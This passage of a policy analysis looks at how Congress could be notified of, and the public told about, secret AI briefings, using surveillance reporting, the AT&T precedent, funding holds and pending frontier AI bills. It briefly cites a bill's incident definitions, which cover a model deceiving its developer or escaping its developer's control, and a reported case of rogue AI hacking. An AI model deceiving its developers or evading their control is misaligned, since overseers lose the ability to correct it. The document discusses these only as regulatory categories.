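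The surveillance statistics have the best record of being published on time. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) lists release dates of 28 April 2023, 30 April 2024, 5 May 2025 and 1 April 2026, so it met the April deadline in three of the last four years and missed it by five days in the other. It probably helped that ODNI had begun publishing such figures voluntarily in 2014, a year before Congress made many of them compulsory. The figures have not always been accurate, however, and the 2023 report disclosed errors in the NSA's counts for 2017 to 2021.

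Section 1873 also requires the federal courts' administrative office to publish its own count of surveillance applications and their outcomes, in the *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. Outsiders can compare this count with the figures from the Director of National Intelligence. The check isn't fully independent, because the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first review the courts' report for classified material.

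Officials seem to take all the time the law allows to release court opinions. Two rulings from early 2025 came out 178 and 180 days after the court issued them. But the U.S. Code counts its 180-day limit from the start of the review and sets no deadline for starting one, so an outsider cannot tell whether the continued secrecy of the March 2026 opinion on section 702 breaks the law. One of the Code's rules on releasing opinions is worth copying. If the Director refuses to release an opinion, the public must still get an unclassified summary of its legal reasoning.

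The report on software flaws is much shorter and has a worse publication record. Since 2022 the U.S. Code has required the Director to publish each year how many flaws the government disclosed through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and how many of those it knows have been patched. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* found that the duty reached back to 2018, but by early 2025 only the figures for fiscal 2023 were public. Senator Ron Wyden had posted them after getting them from the Director's office.

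That one-page document, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, reports 39 disclosed flaws, including ten that came from reconsidering earlier decisions. It lists the number patched as "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that figure. The law also leaves the number of flaws the government kept out of the public figures, though most readers would want to know it. Officials used to claim that they disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was still true in 2023, they kept about four at most, but the public cannot check.

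The diplomatic history series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, has excellent rules, but its volumes often come out late. Under the U.S. Code, editors must mark every deletion and may not omit anything to conceal "a defect of policy". Agencies have 120 days to review the documents they wrote, yet many reviews take a decade or more, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on The Foreign Relations of the United States* for 2025. Agencies were still reviewing 46 volumes, 25 of which had been in review for at least five years. That year the department published the first of 33 planned volumes on President George H. W. Bush. All 33 were due by January 2023, 30 years after he left office.

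An official advisory committee was already reporting "no progress" towards the thirty-year rule in 2011, according to FAS's *Secrecy overwhelms*. The Secretary of State must tell Congress every year how far the department is from meeting the deadline, but this requirement has been more reliable at producing explanations for the delay than at getting the books published.

One office produces the surveillance statistics, which are just numbers, while several agencies must agree on how the history volumes describe old secrets. That probably accounts for much of the difference, but it doesn't explain why one office that had to publish two software figures mostly did not. An AI statute should therefore keep counts separate from any text that needs clearance, and require agencies to record every figure they will have to publish. The logs and quarterly lists in the draft would already contain most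 of these figures.

### How a count can give away a secret

Even a large total can point to a single event. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) counts how often the NSA, at another agency's request, revealed an American's identity that it had masked in an intelligence report. The number rose from 12,873 in 2024 to 24,487 in 2025 because of one intelligence report on foreign hackers' attempts to compromise critical infrastructure.

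AI briefings are far fewer and come from a handful of companies, so the problem is worse. Suppose there are three frontier developers, here called Alder, Birch and Cedar, and they give these significant briefings in the first half of 2028:

| | Codebreaking | Cyberattack | Biology | Research acceleration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Birch | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
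| Cedar | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| All | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

The government publishes only the bottom row, and adds that it made one request to pause work. Birch's managers know that Birch gave no briefings on codebreaking, so the four briefings must have come from Alder or Cedar. Alder's chief scientist once told an interviewer that the company does no cryptographic research, which leaves Cedar. If the previous report showed no codebreaking briefings, the discovery is recent. If Cedar also dropped a planned cryptography paper in May, Birch can guess that Cedar received the request to pause. A foreign intelligence service with a source at Birch would now know which company to break into and what to look for, although nobody leaked a classified document. If the report had covered thirty developers, the interview would have ruled out only one of them.

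Section 1874 deals with a similar problem for companies that receive secret surveillance orders. PolicyRisk's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* reproduces the four formats they may use. A company can report every six months in bands of 1,000 or 500, with separate figures for different kinds of order. It can use bands of 250 if it combines all kinds of order. It can use bands of 100 only in an annual report on a period that ended at least a year earlier. Congress let companies use narrower bands only if they gave less detail or waited longer to report.

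All the bands start at zero, so a company that received no orders looks the same as one that received a few. Starting at zero matters for AI briefings too, because a band of 1–9 for codebreaking would reveal that there had been at least one.

Bands this wide would be useless for 18 briefings, but bands of ten would work if the report also pooled subjects. Codebreaking and cyberattack together make ten briefings, which the report would show as 10–19. Birch could subtract its own three and learn that Alder and Cedar together gave between 7 and 16 briefings on the two subjects, which would be of little use. The statute should fix the pools in advance, because if officials could merge codebreaking into a larger category only when the numbers looked sensitive, its disappearance from the report would suggest that they were.

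A developer could still help readers work out how many briefings other developers gave by publishing its own numbers. If the government published the exact total of 18 and Alder and Birch published their figures of 4 and 6, anyone could work out that Cedar gave 8. If the government instead published the range 10–19, readers would learn only that Cedar gave between 0 and 9. The companies covered by section 1874 are under secrecy orders, so Congress could set the terms on which they publish. AI developers usually aren't under such orders, and a law that stopped them from announcing "we gave no briefings" would raise free-speech problems.

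### A sample report

Here is what the public would see for the invented half-year, if the government had made two requests to developers and limited one notice to the Gang of Eight:

| January–June 2028 | Published by 31 December 2028 | Published by 30 June 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant briefings | 10–19 | 18 |
| – on codebreaking or cyberattack | 10–19 | 10 |
| – on all other subjects | 0–9 | 8 |
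| Requests to pause work or withhold a model | 0–4 | 2 |
| Notices limited to the Gang of Eight | 0–4 | 1 |
| Longest time from a briefing to the first notice to Congress | 9 days | 9 days |

The last row can be exact from the start because it describes the government's conduct and reveals little about any discovery. Nine days is two more than the draft statute allows, so a reader would know that at least one agency had broken the law. The report would not list companies or agencies.

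The first version contains little information. Readers cannot tell from "0–4" whether the government asked anyone to stop, which is probably what they most want to know. Publishing exact figures a year after the period ends makes up for some of this. Section 1874 similarly allows more precise figures after a longer delay.

Half-yearly reports would contain smaller counts than annual ones, which makes them riskier to publish. But if the statute took effect in mid-2027, half-yearly reporting would give the public two banded reports and one set of exact figures before the secrecy powers expired on 30 June 2029. With an annual report on the same delay, the figures for 2028 would come out on the day the powers expired.

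### How long to wait

A report published after only a short delay can alert attackers to a weakness before anyone has repaired it. If the government had published exact counts 30 days after each quarter, the figures for July to September 2026 would have appeared on 30 October. They would have revealed a sudden cluster of codebreaking briefings about a month before the NSA told network owners what to do. Under the six-month rule, banded figures for that period would appear by 30 June 2027.

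A long delay makes technical information worthless. Section 1874 requires companies that report in the two widest bands to omit the first order for a new service for 540 days, presumably so that targets don't learn that the government can now monitor it. At METR's estimated doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow about thirtyfold in those 540 days. Under the thirty-year rule, the public would read about the encryption talks in 2056. The government's conduct stays relevant longer than the technical details. Voters in 2029 might still care that an agency had hidden a request from Congress in 2027.

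For an ordinary software flaw, tying release to an event, such as the arrival of a patch, is often more sensible than picking a number of days. But some patches take years. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of flaws generally lasted seven years or more. AI has also increased the number of flaws waiting for repair. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reported in July that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and that several maintainers were struggling to keep up. Replacing a widely used form of encryption involves many separate owners, so it may never have a clear completion date. The government would also have to know that a repair was complete, which it apparently does not track for ordinary software flaws.

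A public launch is easier to observe, but the developer controls it. If officials persuaded a company never to release a model, the event would never happen, and the public would never learn of the request. An event should therefore be able to bring publication forward but not postpone it indefinitely:

> (a) The Director of National Intelligence shall publish the required figures in bands within six months after each half-year ends, and the exact figures within 12 months after it ends.
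>
> (b) The Director shall publish a summary of each request to a developer covered by this Act within 30 days after the earliest of the public release of the model concerned, an official public statement about the matter, the completion of repairs to the affected systems, or the date 18 months after the request. If repairs are unfinished at 18 months, the Director may postpone the summary once, for up to 12 months.
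>
> (c) The Director may delete trade secrets and details that would help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, but shall mark and explain each deletion. The Director shall not delete anything to conceal an error or a breach of this Act. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community shall read the original and state publicly whether the deletions make the summary misleading.
>
> (d) If the figures are more than 30 days late, the Inspector General shall publish them from the logs, and the President may not limit any new notice to the Gang of Eight until the figures are public.

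In the encryption case, the NSA's warning on 2 December would have counted as an official statement, so a summary of the request to pause would be due by 1 January 2027. The summary could leave out the mathematics.

The draft does not require the public report to include the full text of notices. The history series suggests that agencies would argue for years over releasing it, and the rule that opens State Department records after 25 years exempts material on US codebreaking.

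Clause (c) uses the inspector general because the other obvious reviewer, an outside panel, depends on the department it reviews. The advisory committee for the history series has a legal right to see the original documents, but the State Department cancelled its September and December 2025 meetings, according to PolicyRisk's *State Department Ditches History Committee Meetings for 2025* (2025). The inspector general also works under the Director, so clause (d) adds a penalty that does not rely on that office. The executive loses a power it values until the figures appear. The State Department has never faced such a penalty for a late volume.

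### What developers already have to publish

State law makes some information about frontier models public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The report must cover matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. If the developer's annual revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

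Much of the rest goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stays confidential. Large developers send the office summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

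Under SB 53, the public would have learned almost nothing about the encryption research. The companies were testing unreleased models, so no launch report was due. Most of the law's definitions of an incident require actual harm, and nobody had reported any. The work might have appeared in the quarterly summaries, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. That does not obviously describe researchers studying mathematics with a model's help. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) found a similar gap in the law's coverage of an OpenAI hacking incident.

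From January 2027 California must publish annual anonymised reports on safety incidents and summaries of whistleblower complaints, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. There are so few large developers that removing names may not hide who was involved, so the state will also need to report figures in ranges or combine them.

New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) regards California's law as a first step and argues that the state still has to prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. California may soon add to its requirements. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on mandatory independent checks and wider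 incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The state announced its next steps on 18 November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

SB 53's rule on redactions would improve clause (c). It lets developers cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify each cut as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. A federal law should contain that rule in full, along with its own definition of a public release, because state laws may not last. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. If the federal deadline depended on a company's filing in California and a court struck down SB 53, nothing would start the 30-day period.

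## What happens when the executive or a developer refuses

A President may claim that the Constitution excuses the government from a reporting deadline, and a developer may reply that officials told it to say nothing. Both have happened under earlier laws, so a drafter should plan for them.

### The executive's case

The Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), finished about six weeks after the Iran arms sales became public, makes the boldest version of the President's argument. It argues that the Constitution gives the President the conduct of foreign relations, except for the parts it assigns to Congress. Congress may inquire into agencies in order to legislate, but it may not use its control of money to make the President surrender a constitutional power. Officials should therefore read a reporting law to leave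 the President as much discretion as its words allow. On this view, notice is "timely" if it comes once the President judges that disclosure will not endanger the operation, and a limit in days would interfere with any operation that takes longer.

This has a sensible practical basis. The lawyers quoted John Jay, who wrote in *The Federalist* that some informants would trust the President to keep a secret but not the Senate, still less "a large popular assembly". A developer that fears leaks to its rivals might likewise trust the executive more than Congress.

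Executive lawyers also rely on *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a submarine base because the Navy denied him a security clearance, and the Supreme Court held that a civil service appeals board could not review the denial. Justice Blackmun wrote that the President's authority to control access to national security information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Officials have since quoted the case in letters to Congress about who may see classified material.

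The President could separately invoke executive privilege to keep some communications confidential. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected an absolute privilege but suggested that military and diplomatic secrets deserve more protection. The privilege might cover advice to the President about whether to ask an AI developer to pause, but it would be much harder to argue that it covers the date of the request.

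A President can announce such objections in advance in a signing statement, a written comment issued when signing a bill. It cannot change the law, but it shows agencies how the President expects them to apply it. President George H. W. Bush used one in 1991 to play down the new wording on timely notice.

Sometimes the executive ignores a deadline. Congress had required 120 days' notice before the United States announced its withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allows observation flights over members' territory. The Congressional Research Service's *OLC* reports that the Trump administration skipped the notice and that the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional. The United States left the treaty before the next inauguration, without giving Congress time to act.

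### Congress's case

Congress can point to its constitutional powers to raise the armed forces, declare war and decide what the government may spend, which it needs information to use well. The 1986 memorandum accepts that Congress can usually show a legitimate need for information about the agencies it funds.

Presidents have also operated under reporting laws for half a century. In October 1989 the White House (1989) told the Senate intelligence committee that President Bush expected to give prior notice of almost all covert actions, and notice "within a few days" of the rest. Any longer delay would rest on the President's constitutional authority. According to *Response to Senator Cohen on 48 Hour Notification and Covert Action* (Rostow, 1989), William Barr of the Justice Department had already drafted a narrower reading of the 1986 memorandum, under which the President could wait only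 in extraordinary circumstances, such as a risk to life, and only while those circumstances lasted. This record falls short of a constitutional concession, because both branches expressly reserved their constitutional positions when Congress passed the 1980 law.

*Egan* is also narrower than the letters suggest. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a memorandum for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the Court was interpreting a statute about employee appeals. The Court left room for a different result where Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", so an AI statute should state expressly which members and staff may receive the information.

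Congress's case seems stronger for AI briefings than for covert action. The Justice Department's 1986 argument depends on distinguishing foreign from domestic affairs, and its lawyers conceded in the memorandum that the President may need legislation to control what Americans do at home. Most AI briefings involve an American company on American soil. The lawyers also admitted that they had worked in haste and that there was room for dispute.

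The executive has a stronger case for refusing to inform Congress once the NSA plans to use a developer's discovery against a foreign government. The statute should therefore put the duty to report the briefing and the duty to report the planned use of the discovery in separate sections, and provide that either remains in force if a court strikes down the other.

### Why courts rarely settle the matter

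*United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (Leventhal, 1976) describes the closest precedent. A House subcommittee investigating warrantless wiretaps subpoenaed AT&T for the FBI's letters requesting telephone lines. AT&T was ready to comply, but President Ford instructed it to decline "as an agent of the United States". When AT&T seemed likely to hand over the letters anyway, the Justice Department sued and won an injunction.

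The appeals court avoided deciding who was right and first told the parties to negotiate. When they still disagreed, Judge Leventhal (1977) rejected both branches' claims to absolute authority and set out a compromise. The subcommittee's staff would compare ten randomly chosen FBI memoranda with the edited versions, and a judge would hear disputes in private. The injunction stayed in force in the meantime.

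The subcommittee had wanted a quarter of the 217 memoranda on foreign surveillance, or about 54. If 5 percent of the edited versions were misleading, a sample of ten would have had about a 40 percent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 54 about a 96 percent chance. The court's compromise was therefore a poor way to check the government's honesty.

Judges hesitate in these cases partly because they have no good way to weigh Congress's need for a document against the chance of a leak. They also prefer to let the branches bargain, which takes time. The second AT&T ruling came 13 months after the subpoena. At METR's estimated doubling time, the best models' time horizon would grow about twelvefold in that period. A House subpoena also expires when the Congress that issued it ends.

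### Written reasons and wider access

The mildest tool is to require the executive to explain in writing why it did not notify Congress. Under the 1980 law, a President who gave no prior notice of a covert action owed an explanation only when later informing Congress, so delaying the notice also delayed the explanation. An AI statute should require the explanation on the day the notice was due, signed by an official whom a committee can question. This will not make a determined President give notice, but it will expose a weak excuse, and an agency that simply forgot may send the notice instead.

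Automatically widening access is a stronger remedy if it does not require the executive's cooperation. The 180-day rule for covert action does, because it relies on the President to act. A better rule would let any member of the Gang of Eight share a restricted notice with the full intelligence committees on the 31st day. The eight cannot share a notice they never received, so the developer's own report should go to the full committees whenever the agency misses its deadline.

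### Withholding money until a report arrives

Congress often forbids an agency to spend part of its budget until a report arrives. For example, the 2014 defence act required a White House policy on deterring cyberattacks. The policy was overdue when Congress passed the 2016 act in November 2015, which withheld some of the Pentagon's money for supporting the White House until the policy arrived. Congress received the policy the next month, 15 months late according to The Washington Times (2016).

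There were other pressures besides the hold. Nextgov's *White House sends cyber deterrence policy to Congress* (2015) mentions the theft of federal personnel records that year, and Federal News Network describes letters from John McCain, who chaired the Senate armed services committee. McCain also complained that the report did little to clarify the policy, so a hold can produce a report without ensuring that it is good.

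A more recent hold on funds had not fully worked after six months. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of boat strikes and the orders for them, according to Michigan Public's *Senate passes $901 billion defense bill that pushes Hegseth for boat strike* (2025). Hegseth said the video would arrive the next day, according to PBS's *What's in the massive spending bill giving the military more funding*. But Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* reported that senators were still demanding unedited video in June 2026, although some members had seen footage.

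Those senators proposed cutting the travel money by 75 percent. They also wanted other overdue material, including "unredacted civilian harm investigations", according to AP's *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026).

Timing may explain part of the failure. The fiscal year begins on 1 October, so an office that spends its travel money evenly would run short around New Year under a 75 percent hold, but not until about 1 July under a 25 percent hold. In June 2026 the Pentagon may not yet have needed the withheld 25 percent.

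An annual bill is also too slow for AI. The statute should contain a standing hold that begins as soon as a notice is late:

> If the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community certifies that a notice is more than 15 days late, the responsible agency may not pay for travel by its head, except in an emergency, until the committees receive the notice. The agency's chief financial officer shall report the state of its travel funds to the committees every 30 days.

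The last sentence is adapted from an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), which would make the Pentagon's comptroller report every 30 days on Hegseth's travel funds. Without such reports, Congress could not easily tell whether the agency was respecting the hold.

Travel funding is a sensible target for a hold because losing it annoys the responsible official without stopping important work. A hold enacted in 2017 is a riskier model. It capped some spending on White House communications at 60 percent until the President delivered a cyber policy report (U.S. Code note, 2017).

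The statute itself has to impose the hold. In its *Response to GAO re B-331564* (2020), the White House budget office (OMB) maintains that agencies have no legal duty to obey a committee's own hold beyond the period a statute allows. It adds that agencies generally comply anyway because they know who controls their funding.

### The bar on spending in section 3094

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 3094* restricts spending on intelligence activities, but it does not bar all spending on activities that Congress has not heard about. Funding for a covert action requires a signed finding, so an agency can meet that condition even if the President keeps the finding from Congress. Other intelligence work must usually be funded with money that Congress specifically authorised for it. If the NSA moved funds from another programme to exploit a developer's discovery, it would have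 to notify the intelligence and appropriations committees first. But its ordinary codebreaking budget might already cover the work, in which case it would not have to give notice.

The executive has read this law narrowly before. The 1986 memorandum conceded that a literal reading of an earlier version might require advance notice of every covert action, but it called the provision "clumsily drafted" and concluded that the President could still withhold notice.

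The U.S. Code's *Limitation on transfer of funds between CIA and Department of Defense* is a cleaner model. It bars certain transfers unless the CIA director or the Secretary of Defense "has notified" the appropriations committees. A drafter could do the same for AI:

> No agency may spend money to use a capability it learned of in an AI briefing against a foreign target, or to help a foreign government do so, until it has sent the congressional intelligence committees the notice required by this Act. This section does not restrict spending to repair systems or warn their owners.

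Agency lawyers would then insist on the notice, just as they insist on a finding. The executive would probably object that the clause puts a condition on foreign intelligence. But the agency could meet the condition in an hour by sending a notice it was already required to send, and Congress would gain no power to reject the operation. The bar would have no effect if an agency learned of a capability but did not use it.

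### Subpoenas and nominations

Congress has difficulty enforcing a subpoena against executive officials. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute someone for defying Congress, and it does not prosecute officials who follow the President's claim of privilege. A statute lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but it excludes most cases against executive officials acting in their official roles. The House has sued on its own authority, but this has been slow. It subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer its questions until June 2021.

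Subpoenas are more useful against companies than against the executive, because companies cannot claim executive privilege for themselves and usually want to avoid a contempt case. The executive may still step in, as it did in the AT&T dispute.

Senators can also delay a nomination until they get what they want. When the Senate intelligence committee was considering John Brennan, President Obama's nominee to run the CIA, in 2013, its members had long sought Justice Department opinions on killing Americans abroad who were suspected of terrorism. The White House gave the committee access to the opinions on the day the committee voted to approve Brennan.

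Holding up a nomination is probably the fastest tool when the President badly wants someone confirmed, but there may be no suitable nominee when a required notice fails to arrive, and a President can often use acting officials instead. A single senator's hold has also been weaker since the autumn of 2025, when the Senate majority began confirming lower-level nominees in groups. The House has no vote on nominations.

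### Can a developer tell Congress directly?

A developer is usually free to tell the intelligence committees about its own unclassified research, but it needs to be more careful about repeating what officials told it. If the NSA gives a developer a classified assessment of something the developer discovered, the developer can still describe the discovery but cannot freely repeat the assessment. The FBI letters in the AT&T case were also government communications, so the injunction in that case is a weak precedent for stopping a company from discussing its own work.

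Companies may stay quiet even without an injunction. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Telecommunications Companies Respond to Committee Inquiry into NSA Wiretapping Program Participation* (2007) records that the committee asked AT&T, Verizon and Qwest in October 2007 about their part in the NSA's surveillance. CBS News reported that all three declined to say whether they had given the agencies access to Americans' records. AT&T's lawyer complained of being "caught in the middle". The Director of National Intelligence had invoked the state secrets privilege, which normally keeps evidence out of lawsuits, to stop AT&T from confirming or denying anything.

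Congress could pass a law classifying private AI research, as it did for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that using such a law to block publication would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Courts presume these bans unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Publishing a working attack on common encryption might meet that test, but describing it to a few senators in a secure room would be much less likely to do so.

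Secrecy agreements are a more ordinary obstacle. A private agreement generally does not excuse a company from a subpoena, but it can frighten an engineer who wants to speak voluntarily. The government's own agreements must state that they do not override existing rights to communicate with Congress. That statement preserves whatever rights a person already has and creates no new ones, which may not help a developer's employee much. The problem would grow if the NSA made private researchers get clearances, because they would have to sign such agreements. A statute could remove the doubt:

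An official's request or instruction to stay silent would not excuse a developer from a duty under the statute, and the developer would have to report the request or instruction to the congressional intelligence committees within 48 hours. A term in any agreement, whenever signed, would be void to the extent that it prevents or penalises giving a committee information about a frontier developer's models, research or dealings with the government. Anyone giving a committee classified information, or details that would help someone reproduce a dangerous capability, would have to use the committee's secure procedures. Nobody would be liable for a disclosure that complies with these rules, and the disclosure would not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

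Clause (a) covers agreements with investors, suppliers and agencies as well as employers. Clause (b) answers the strongest objection, that an angry employee could spread an attack method by emailing it to a committee. Clause (c) would have helped AT&T in 2007, because the company could have told the White House that the law gave it no choice. The executive would probably cite *Egan* against the clause where classified information is involved, and Congress could reply that it had now "specifically" provided otherwise.

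### Can Congress compel a developer to report?

Congress can probably require most of the reports in the draft. Trade secrets are a form of property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals them after promising confidentiality. But the Court did not object to requiring companies to submit such data as a condition of selling a pesticide. A confidential report to a committee therefore carries less legal risk than publication, though a developer could argue that reporting research on an unreleased model is not a condition of selling anything.

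The First Amendment also limits laws that force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation, because the judges thought it required opinions on controversial questions. A statute can more safely demand dates, test results and the text of an official's request. An estimate of research speed is more open to challenge, so the statute should require companies to calculate it by a method filed in advance and should avoid questions such as whether they consider their progress dangerous.

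The executive would normally collect any fine from a developer that refused to report, but officials would be unlikely to punish a silence they had asked for. The statute could therefore extend the Senate's existing court procedure to missing developer reports and give the House the same right.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January, as WilmerHale notes in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026). The Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, but Democrats will chair the committees, issue the subpoenas and decide when the Senate votes on a nominee. They can also add a budget hold to a bill the President needs. Any House subpoena from the current Congress will lapse, so the new House will have to reissue it.

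President Trump can still veto the statute or a later hold. The administration may also become more reluctant to share secrets with committees its opponents run, and may find it easier to present a dispute over a missing notice as partisan. More disputes could reach court, where delay usually favours whoever holds the documents.

Congress has more reason to use its tools under divided government, but members sometimes act against their own party's President. Republicans controlled both chambers when they agreed to the first hold on Hegseth's travel. A statute should not depend on members being willing to do this. When one party controls Congress and the White House, the senior minority member of an intelligence committee may be the only committee leader who wants to enforce a deadline. That member should be able to ask the inspector general whether a notice is late, and the inspector general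 should have to answer within seven days.

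## Testing a draft against the pending bills and the encryption disclosures

Several pending bills deal with frontier AI, so a drafter who has chosen rules on notice, secrecy and enforcement should check whether one of them already contains those rules. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 will expire when the new Congress opens. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it and could change the text.

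### The Senate intelligence bill

The U.S. Senate's intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027, S. 4615, has a title on AI. Senator Tom Cotton reported the bill from the intelligence committee on 20 May 2026, which put it on the full Senate's calendar. Under at least seven of the bill's sections, the intelligence committees would receive a report or briefing about AI. The three below come closest to the subject of AI briefings.

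| | Section 701: sharing pilot | Section 705: new uses of AI | Section 710: AI vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The approaching end of the pilot | The calendar | The bill's enactment |
| Who reports | NSA director | Director of National Intelligence | NSA director |
| Deadline | 90 days before the pilot ends | 90 days after enactment, then every 180 days | 90 days after enactment, once |
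| Recipients | Intelligence committees | Intelligence committees | Intelligence committees |
| Technical help for members | None | None | None |
| Audit | The NSA evaluates its own pilot | None | None |
| Expiry | Three years after the pilot starts | 1 October 2032 | One-off |
| Public version | Unclassified report, but no duty to publish it | None | None required |

Under section 701, the NSA's AI Security Center would run a pilot to share intelligence about foreign threats with companies that supply AI to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. Most of the information would go from the government to the companies. A developer could use the pilot to report that Chinese hackers were after its codebreaking research, but it would have no particular reason to report the research itself. Congress would receive one report, on how well the pilot had worked. If the bill became law on 1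 January 2027 and the NSA took the full 180 days to start the pilot, that report would be due around 1 April 2030.

Two parts of section 701 would also hinder a notification law. A participating company may share the intelligence it receives only with other eligible companies and intelligence agencies, unless the NSA authorises more. Congress is not on that list, so an engineer would need the NSA's permission to repeat an NSA warning to a senator. Adding "or a congressional intelligence committee" to the list would fix this.

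The other problem is the exemption from public disclosure, which keeps anything a company shares under the section out of public records, whatever other federal or state laws require. This makes sense for trade secrets, but if the talks took place within the pilot, an agency could cite the exemption to keep a request to pause research out of a delayed public report. The exemption should therefore not cover the figures and summaries that a notification law requires. It does not mention Congress, so it gives an agency no good reason to withhold a notice from the committees.

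Section 704 would create a new way for the NSA to learn about unreleased models. Outside researchers could test companies' models at the AI Security Center before release, with the companies' consent, and the NSA would use the results to advise companies on security. The section adds no requirement to report to Congress. It also directs the NSA to use resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the committee approved the section.

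Section 705 would require the Director of National Intelligence to report any new use of AI that an intelligence agency is *considering* for the following year. That low standard is worth copying because an agency cannot avoid reporting by postponing a decision. But if the NSA considered using a developer's model for codebreaking, the report would describe the planned use and could omit what the developer had disclosed. It could also come almost six months later.

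Section 710 concerns whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle weaknesses in AI systems, which are different from weaknesses in encryption that an AI system discovers. The section's one briefing on flaws found by AI would focus on how many there are and whether the process can handle that number.

The committee has written deadlines into other provisions of the bill. Section 622 would require the President to tell the intelligence committees within 15 days of deciding to increase, reduce or suspend intelligence sharing with Israel, and to describe the change, the reasons and the likely effects. Section 709 would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses an export of US model weights or certain chips. The bill would therefore give Congress advance notice of plans to let a company make such a sale, but sections 701 to 710 would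 not require notice when officials ask a company to stop selling. The reports and briefings required by those sections would not have to include what a developer had told an agency about its unreleased models or the pace of its research.

The House intelligence bill's new powers for the inspector general would help to enforce a duty to notify, but they would not create one.

### The three frontier AI bills

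Three other bills would regulate the developers directly. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since released a revised version that Obernolte has not formally joined. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

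The table follows the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the newsletter Transformer.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
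| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Republican sponsor | No | No | Yes |

All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, so the government would receive a lot of information about unreleased models. As far as their sponsors have described them, none would send that information to the intelligence committees. SAFE is probably the easiest to change, because Beyer says in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that the sponsors are still seeking comments on the text.

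The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how a reporting law can fail to cover the encryption disclosures. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things: someone steals or tampers with a model, a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, the developer loses control of a model, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. None of these had happened when Anthropic told the NSA that its codebreaking research was going unexpectedly well. A developer whose research had doubled in speed would also have no incident to report.

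The same bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An official may raise that threshold but not lower it. The official must consider more efficient algorithms, which are usually a reason to lower a computing threshold. Over time, the law would therefore probably miss more of the models it was meant to cover.

The July text contains one useful precedent, a procedure for state attorneys general to opt in to receive certain reports and referrals by a secure route. A statute could give the intelligence committees the same right.

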